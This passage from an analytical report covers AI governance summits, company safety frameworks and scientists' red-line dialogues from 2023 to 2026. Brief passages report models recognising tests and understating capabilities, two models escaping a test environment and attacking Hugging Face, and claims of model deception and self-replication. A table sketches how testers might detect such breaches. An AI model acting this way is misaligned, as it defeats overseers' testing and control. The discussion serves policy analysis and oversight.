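The organisers set a limit of about 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused, according to their introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, gave the small size of the venue as the reason, Verdict reported in *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. About 150 people attended.

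The organisers focused the summit mainly on frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They also included a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. The two kinds of risk they chose were misuse, such as a criminal using a model to prepare a biological attack or cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to align with their values and intentions.

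This definition depends on what "today's most advanced models" means. If the phrase always refers to the newest models, the definition no longer covers the ones that worried ministers in 2023, although they are as capable as they were then. If it refers to the best models of November 2023, the definition now covers cheap models that anyone can download.

### What both the United States and China could sign

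In the declaration that the UK government published on the first day, the countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They mentioned misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They attributed these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing.

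The declaration's phrase about human intent reappears in the AI Act's recital on general-purpose models. European negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, a month after the EU joined the declaration at Bletchley. The distinctive wording suggests that the declaration was among the "international approaches" the lawmakers credited, though they might have regulated these models without the summit.

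The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "superintelligence", which FLI's guests had accepted at Asilomar in 2017. But the governments of most of the leading AI powers accepted at Bletchley that loss of control was a risk worth their attention, whereas the Asilomar signatories had spoken only for themselves.

The negotiators' drafts are not public, so outsiders can only infer from the final text what the United States and China could not agree on. The text does not require anyone to test a model, license it or keep it off the market, and it contains no criterion for deciding that a model is too dangerous. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. It allows countries to differ according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase it uses twice. It mentions human rights but not democracy or surveillance. It also omits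 military AI, where the two countries are direct rivals.

A government that requires official approval for every chatbot before release and one that leaves all testing to the companies could both truthfully say they are following the Bletchley Declaration. Its few definite promises concern cooperation, such as supporting a network of scientific research on frontier AI and meeting again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed that governments should have a part in testing the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies or their subsidiaries, but not China. The list does not show whether China declined to join or Britain never asked it. In total, 29 governments (including New Zealand, which joined in 2024) and the EU accepted a general warning, but only a little over a third of that number supported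 a plan for testing.

Participants also discussed stronger measures, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists as matters for later summits:

- turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer has proved it safe
- testing models early in training as well as before release
- setting standards for how often a machine may fail or surprise its users
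- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure

Britain published this summary in its own name, so it could include ideas that many of the guests would have refused to sign. The summary is therefore a better guide than the declaration to what people discussed at Bletchley, but nobody is committed to anything on the list.

### Seoul and the companies' commitments

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The leaders who endorsed the Seoul Declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues note that China sent a delegation but did not sign.

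In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by the Australian Government, leaders described the summits as a forum for advancing safety, innovation and inclusivity together, and welcomed related work at the OECD and the United Nations. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU separately agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk.

The companies' promises were more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. One of the first 16 was Zhipu AI, so a Chinese company accepted duties at a summit whose declaration its government did not sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes most of the main duties. In plain terms, each company promised to:

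- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold
- neither develop nor release a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold
- give people inside the company clear responsibility for all this
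- tell the public about its approach, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Before release, its testers find that a new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter, and the testers try to get around both. If they keep succeeding and nobody can fix the problem, the company must not release the model.

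But each company sets its own thresholds. A competitor could decide that only a model able to design and produce a virus without human help is intolerable. It could then release a model as capable as the first company's with no safeguards, and both companies would have kept their commitments.

The commitments still improve on the Asilomar principles in one respect. A company that signed in Seoul has to write down its own standard by a given date, and anyone can check whether the document exists. Asilomar principle 22 does not require a laboratory to explain what "strict" safety measures are.

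### Safety institutes and a scientific report

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the United States announced one the same month. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar by October 2024. The British, American and Japanese institutes employ technical staff to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, do research and help develop standards. None of the three can order a company to change or withdraw a model.

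Araujo and colleagues think that the British preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced all three institutes. Their similar designs support this view, since governments seldom invent the same kind of institution independently within four months. The British institute, however, grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, and the summit mainly gave it a new name and an international role.

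The institutes also depended on the companies' goodwill. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Some analysts worry that relying on good relations with companies will make it hard for institutes to judge them impartially. In 2025, Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

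The governments at Bletchley also supported a report on the state of the science, and Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The participating countries nominated members of an advisory panel. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026. The report assesses evidence but does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing views on regulation to support it. It is the clearest case of a promise made at Bletchley being kept, though it is much harder to establish whether the report has changed any official decisions.

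### Who kept the Seoul promises

Outsiders have checked the companies' frameworks in several ways, and the stricter the check, the worse the companies do.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks without endorsing their contents. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, made when xAI had published only a draft, lists 11 of the 20 companies. Nvidia later became the twelfth, and the table shows the count after that addition.

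| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

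The total was still 12 at the end of 2025. All three Chinese signatories were among those that had published nothing.

The Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, assessed the original 16 signatories against each part of the promise and published its results on 19 February 2025, just after the deadline. A majority had failed on at least one part, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's list counts both Meta and xAI as having published, so a company could evidently publish a document without covering everything it had promised to include.

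In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded the contents of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the frameworks would have scored 52%, so a large part of the shortfall was not due to a lack of known methods. The standard is demanding, since aviation regulators have had decades to learn from crashes, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

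None of these checks shows whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell, and proposes that companies hire independent reviewers to find out. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since September 2023, according to METR's revision history. In February 2026, Semafor reported that version 3.0 had weakened the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds, which has no exception for competition. A tracker that counts documents would still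 record Anthropic as compliant throughout. Anthropic might reply that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival continues. That is a reason to want a rule for everyone, but 20 companies had already promised in Seoul to follow the same rule.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading companies, which were preparing for new legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. But it described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

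METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a framework before the Seoul summit began. The other nine of the 12 companies published theirs afterwards, several within weeks of the February deadline. Some might have done so anyway to keep up with the leaders, but the timing suggests that the fixed date and public list of names influenced them.

The frameworks also have some legal force through California's SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models builds on them. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, add that the summits strengthened safety teams' position within AI companies. They give no evidence for this, and two of them are from Google DeepMind, so they may have seen it happen but are also interested parties.

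### The dispute over narrowing

On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a missed opportunity. Three British bodies coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data. Amnesty International and American and European union federations also signed. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes much of the text. The signatories described a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode.

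The signatories made two complaints, one about who was invited and one about the summit's subject. The guest list largely supports the first. The TUC, whose member unions represent 5.5 million workers, had no seat, while the industry had 40. But Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both signed the letter, were on the guest list, and ministers had held a round table with civil society groups beforehand. The letter accurately called civil society's involvement "selective and limited".

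The organisers could have included unions and still kept the subject narrow. Union members would be among the first to notice if a company skimped on testing, and unions have long experience of negotiating over dangerous work. The organisers had also left mass automation to other meetings, although frontier models are the systems most likely to cause it.

Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) warned against letting "speculative discourses" about existential threats lead the summit. Damini Satija of Amnesty pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters the week before. Critics therefore suspected that focusing on the dangers of future AI could let the government avoid questions about the systems it was already using.

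The organisers denied that they were belittling bias, misinformation or job losses. They argued that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments were already dealing with these problems, and that the summit should complement their work. The existing sets of principles partly support this argument, since most covered fairness and privacy and few dealt with loss of control. But prominence in guidelines does not guarantee enforcement. Britain at the time relied on existing regulators to apply a light touch, and few officials had the power to help a worker dismissed by an algorithm.

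The organisers also argued that a small, focused meeting would get more done. Velasco and colleagues defend this view by citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they think succeeded partly because its scope was clear. They fear that a summit on every problem AI causes would draw in many more companies and get caught up in disputes over issues like social media. As a compromise, they propose two tracks, with a core group of countries and leading companies working on advanced AI and a wider group discussing its public benefits.

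UNESCO's members had agreed on a much broader text in 2021, so governments did not need a narrow agenda to produce one. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions fairness, privacy and bias. The case for a small group is stronger for practical steps, because it is difficult to imagine 193 countries agreeing in two days on which laboratories should submit which models for testing. Britain's experience suggests that a convener can get a vague text from many governments or a specific one from a few. The agenda widened again at the next summit in the series, in Paris.

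People at Bletchley raised the excluded subjects anyway. By the UK government's own account, participants on both days wanted governments to tackle existing harms as urgently as frontier risks, and noted that governments could do both.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the critics' argument in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

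Participants who read headlines warning of catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms such as bias stayed high. This suggests that the warnings did not distract them from those harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two. It is weaker evidence about long campaigns, because reading a few headlines once is very different from hearing the same message from ministers and company heads for a year. People may also say in a survey that they care about several problems but write to their member of parliament about only one.

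The experiments provide the least evidence about governments, which were the critics' main target. Ministers' time, places at a summit and research money are limited in a way that concern is not. If a ministry with ten officials working on discrimination by algorithms moved four of them to biological weapons, the official effort against discrimination would fall by 40%, even if the public remained just as worried about it.

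The money spent on frontier safety did not necessarily all come from work on present harms. The £100 million for Britain's taskforce might otherwise have gone to equality regulators, to subsidies for AI companies, or to something unrelated to technology. To find out, a researcher would have to compare budgets, staff and enforcement cases before and after Bletchley, preferably with those of similar countries that did not attend.

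## Scientists' meetings on red lines and research priorities, 2023 to 2026

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments could choose its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Seven months earlier, a small group of Chinese and Western scientists had begun to propose red lines that would apply to everyone. Participants in larger meetings in San Francisco and Singapore tried to agree on what researchers should work on, rather than on red lines.

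### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small, invitation-only meetings that end in a signed statement. They were founded by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Some guests at the 2017 Asilomar conference had realised how few Chinese researchers they knew, and the dialogues helped researchers get to know their Chinese counterparts.

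The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four held posts at Chinese institutions, and none listed a leading AI company as an employer. The signatories demanded that operators immediately shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, and that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Shutting down every copy requires finding them all, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights and others have downloaded them.

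In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists specified the red lines they had left undefined at Ditchley Park. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, joined the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, on self-replication, power seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. To put pressure on governments, the signatories also proposed that a country have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard.

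The Venice meeting of September 2024 was mainly about enforcement. Bengio, Yao and Hinton signed again, and Futurism also names Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, as a signatory. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the signatories thought highly capable systems might arrive at any time, so they wanted national safety authorities to agree on emergency plans in advance. Developers would have to show these authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing lines. The signatories also called for research on verification, so that countries could check each other's claims. Futurism found the statement relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

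Hinton and 20 others signed the next statement in Shanghai in July 2025, Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports. The statement addressed misalignment, when a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Besides red lines, the signatories asked for research on systems that are safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation. For example, a developer might build a system that can answer questions but cannot act on its own, instead of building a powerful agent and adding filters afterwards.

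In April 2026 the four founders and other scientists met at the Royal Society in London and turned to AI-driven attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

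The London text does not use the term "red line". Its signatories wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Rival governments may find these requests easier to accept than a ban on self-improving systems. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to shut down its country's hospitals, but each may hope to gain from building more capable AI first.

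### Could anyone tell that a system had crossed a line?

The scientists in Beijing wanted methods for testing the red lines before any system was likely to cross them, but their statement does not specify the tests. The table gives a possible test for each line.

| Red line | How a tester might look for a breach | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself, or creating an equally able system, without "explicit human approval and assistance" | See whether it can install a working copy of itself elsewhere on an isolated network | Whether an engineer who approves an AI's training plan without studying it has assisted |
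| Acting to "unduly" increase its power | Record every password, account and sum of money it acquires | How much is undue |
| "Substantially" helping people to design weapons of mass destruction | Compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet | How large an advantage is substantial |
| Being able to carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses" by itself | Set it to attack replicas of real networks | Whether it would do as much damage to a defended network |
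| Being able to "consistently" mislead designers or regulators about the other four | Compare its answers with other evidence of what it can do | Whether it was honest only because it recognised the test |

Before a system is released, testers can look for the abilities that the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid. The red line on power seeking forbids conduct instead, which testers can easily miss if it is rare. Suppose a system takes passwords it does not need in one of every 1,000 tasks. A tester who gives it 500 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give it a million tasks after release, it would be expected to take unneeded passwords about 1,000 times.

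That calculation assumes the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warn that a model may recognise a test and understate its harmful capabilities. A system that crossed the red line on deception could therefore pass the tests for the other four red lines. Registering large training runs, which the Beijing signatories also wanted, would show a government who was building powerful models but not whether the models were deceptive.

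When test results are ambiguous, the burden of proof determines whether a model can be released. If a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the company can release it. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers, who would have to withhold the model until they had convincing evidence that it was safe. They suggested mathematical proof as one kind of evidence, but nobody can prove that a system will never "unduly" increase its power without first defining "unduly" mathematically.

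Some AI systems may already have crossed a red line. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Whether this breached the cyberattack line depends on how much harm counts as "serious". That September, Adam Gleave, who had signed the Ditchley Park statement, and a colleague from another organisation argued that models had shown they could deceive people and replicate themselves, El Cronista reported. If they are right, the Ditchley Park rule would require immediate shutdowns, but governments had not adopted the rule, so it was not binding.

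### Agreement on research in Singapore

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight prepared the paper's first draft by combining the *International AI Safety Report* with other recent research agendas, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The committee sent the draft to all the participants and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The paper mentions no vote, so the committee and its writers apparently judged for themselves which points had broad support.

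Five of the eight committee members had signed the Ditchley Park statement, but the committee consulted a more varied group, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and officials from several governments. The organisers covered only technical research, not policy, and divided it into three areas.

- Risk assessment estimates how likely the agent is to order a dangerous dose and how much harm that would do.
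- Development covers specifying what the agent should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.
- Control covers monitoring the agent once it is running and intervening when it goes wrong. It also includes tracking AI systems across society and helping institutions adapt to them.

The areas overlap, since engineers can treat a filter that blocks dangerous orders as part of the agent's design or as an outside control on it. FLI's 2015 research agenda covered many of the same topics, including verification and control, but the Singapore version gives far more attention to measuring risk.

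Song and colleagues argue that rivals can share some of this research because it brings little competitive advantage and accidents hurt everyone. They compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. A better test for whether a model can help someone make a virus would seldom win a company customers, but if a rival without the test caused a disaster, governments might restrict the whole industry.

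The argument is weaker for research that also improves the product. A method that stops agents from making mistakes makes them safer and easier to sell, so its inventor has a reason to keep it secret. A detailed test of hacking ability may also help hackers. The 2026 edition therefore makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

Leaving out policy made agreement easier, but a list of research topics doesn't specify what a company should do when a model fails a test. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 edition that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use those methods.

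That edition came out of a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appears in the 2025 list. They made societal resilience a fourth area because misuse was growing and prevention alone was not enough. A companion report came closer to setting rules, listing ten principles for managing AI agents. A security auditor could check one of them, that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task.

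### A different guest list in San Francisco

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety started from the view that publishing AI models can make them safer. Columbia University and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, held it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) recounts that twelve people spent six weeks writing a background paper before more than 45 met in person. François and Péran's co-authors include staff of the AI Now Institute and of Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta, which publish or host open models. The convening was part of a series that the hosts had begun in October 2023 with an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison" and drew more than 1,800 signatures.

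These guests were concerned with a developer who downloads an open model and wants to build something safe with it. That developer has to assemble filters and tests from tools that often do not work together, whereas companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some protection. The participants also noticed that there were few tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound. They set five priorities:

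- involving the communities that AI harms
- content filters that can keep up with new uses
- shared safety infrastructure
- safeguards for agents
- broader lists of possible harms

The London signatories also started from the fact that anyone can download an open model, but they reached a different conclusion. Because a developer cannot recall a published model, they wanted the most dangerous information removed from the training data and, in some cases, a delayed release. Both groups could be right about different models. François and colleagues cite American cybersecurity officials who think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway. This is a good argument for publishing a model when similar ones are already available. It is much weaker for the first model that can help an amateur make a virus, because the attacker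 has no other source and a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a software patch.

The hosts chose different subjects as well as different guest lists, so comparing the meetings does not clearly show the effect of the guest list. A few people took part in both discussions. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI, for example, worked on the Columbia text and contributed to the first Singapore Consensus.

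### How far the texts reached

The organisers of the dialogues took their proposals directly to officials. In Beijing the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR AI, which helped organise the first dialogue, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists presented their statement to a group of policymakers, most of whom IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) does not name. These meetings show that the scientists had access to officials, but the enthusiasm may have been mere politeness and may not have led to action.

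The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the best evidence that these meetings influenced a later text. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers cite the Beijing statement as a precedent, and one of their example red lines, a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human authorisation, closely follows that statement's wording.

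At least eight of the 19 Ditchley Park signatories also signed the Global Call, so part of its support came from people who already held these views. But the Call drew more support from within AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation, although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

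The Global Call does not endorse any particular red line. Its organisers present red lines as the lowest common denominator among states, and report that the same six areas of risk emerged "independently" at each of their workshops. "Independently" is too strong, since the same campaign convened all the workshops. The term "red lines" also now covers very different proposals. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) used it for bans on systems that threaten human rights, and the United Nations included red lines among its priorities for a global dialogue in July 2026 (United Nations' *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*). Governments could therefore agree to discuss red lines while some had self-replication in mind and others surveillance.

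The meetings may have influenced the Chinese government, but this is hard to demonstrate. Concordia AI reports that Hinton met Chinese officials privately during his 2025 visit. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". But MIRI traces China's interest in global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue, and Chinese officials have their own scientific advisers. Chinese experts who share the Western signatories' fears may also agree with their own government's complaints. For example, Yi Zeng, who signed at Ditchley Park, co-led a 2025 World Internet Conference report that criticises export controls and technological blockades for making cooperation harder.

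The evidence for an effect on relations between the United States and China is weaker still. The two countries' leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line they share, but it is not one of the five Beijing red lines. In April 2026, the London signatories asked both countries to coordinate, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI when they met later that year. The Global Call's organisers note this discussion but do not claim that the scientists caused it. By then, AI was important enough to trade and security for the two presidents to discuss it without prompting from scientists.

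Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, El Cronista reported. Three weeks later, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, were still asking for an international body to oversee the containment of dangerous systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### The case for talks without authority

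Critics can object that the dialogues bring together people who already believe AI might pose an existential risk and who cannot change what companies do. The guest lists largely support this. The founders, who chose the guests, all held that belief by the time of the first statement. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter and attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. A statement he had helped write would be much stronger evidence of scientific agreement. No signatory at Ditchley Park could order a laboratory to spend a third of its budget on safety.

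This objection applies only in part to the Singapore meetings, because company researchers and officials took part. But they contributed as individuals, and the text they agreed on did not commit their employers to anything.

Defenders of unofficial diplomacy say its purpose is to prepare proposals and contacts that officials can use when they decide to act. They do not claim that scientists can make governments or companies obey, and Bengio told Transformer in 2026 that "the ball is in policymakers' hands". A scientist can suggest an inspection scheme over dinner, learn why the other side would refuse it, and drop it without embarrassing a government. The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War, when cooperation between scientists and governments helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. American scientists, for example, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues before the 1972 treaty on missile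 defences.

If the participants came from countries that distrust each other, it also matters less that they were already convinced. To an American official who thinks no Chinese expert takes loss of control seriously, a statement signed by Yao and Zhang is evidence to the contrary, though it does not show that the Chinese government would accept limits on its own laboratories.

Under the 1972 treaty, each side could use satellites to look for the other's missile defences, which are large and stay in one place. A data centre is also visible from above, but a satellite cannot show whether a model inside it is improving itself. Unless researchers develop the verification methods that the Venice signatories asked for, a government that agreed to the red lines would have to trust its rival to keep them.

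## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026

While scientists were trying to define red lines, the government summits moved on to other subjects. Britain had kept the Bletchley summit small and focused mostly on frontier AI. France and India invited more governments and added jobs, energy, development and access to computing to the agenda. Their declarations had far more signatories than Bletchley's but contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

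### Paris and the two refusals

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes: how work will change, AI that serves the public interest, culture and innovation, global governance, and whether people can trust AI. A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand. According to its chairs, Singh and Verdier, it included ten civil society organisations, seven technology companies, 29 states and six international organisations.

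The closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) sets six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to narrow digital divides
- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- coordinating international governance

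The participants also announced practical projects, including a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network to study AI's effects on jobs. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reports a $400 million investment in the public interest initiative and says that 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments, joined a coalition on AI's environmental impact.

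Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The United States objected to regulation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much of it could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

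People worried about advanced AI thought the summit had sidelined their concerns. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to address security risks and economic disruption with more urgency. The summit's text supports his criticism. Its paragraph on trust and safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments, but the only risk it names is to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. It does not mention the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio's team had published less than two weeks earlier.

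The Paris summit was still useful for safety because it set a deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul, but the summit's statement did not name the companies that had missed the deadline.

### New Delhi and its seven themes

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series to take place in a developing country. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described an event that drew hundreds of thousands of visitors and was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Indian and foreign companies announced large investments, including a pledge of $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries.

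The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras". Under each, the governments acknowledged one or more voluntary initiatives.

| Theme | What the governments acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on wider access to the basic resources for building AI |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses of AI for others to copy |
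| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure |

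The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. The governments "take note" of most of the initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without committing to it. A country could endorse the declaration and ignore the charter on access.

India had planned to release the text on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day. The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was already a huge consensus and that "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes him comparing the more than 70 signatories he had by then with about 60 in Paris.

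By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had joined the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The delay apparently brought in more signatories but did not change the text. A revised draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated to member states' delegations, matches the published declaration except for minor grammar and spelling corrections. Governments may have negotiated over earlier drafts, but they had settled the wording before the summit opened.

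### What the companies promised in New Delhi

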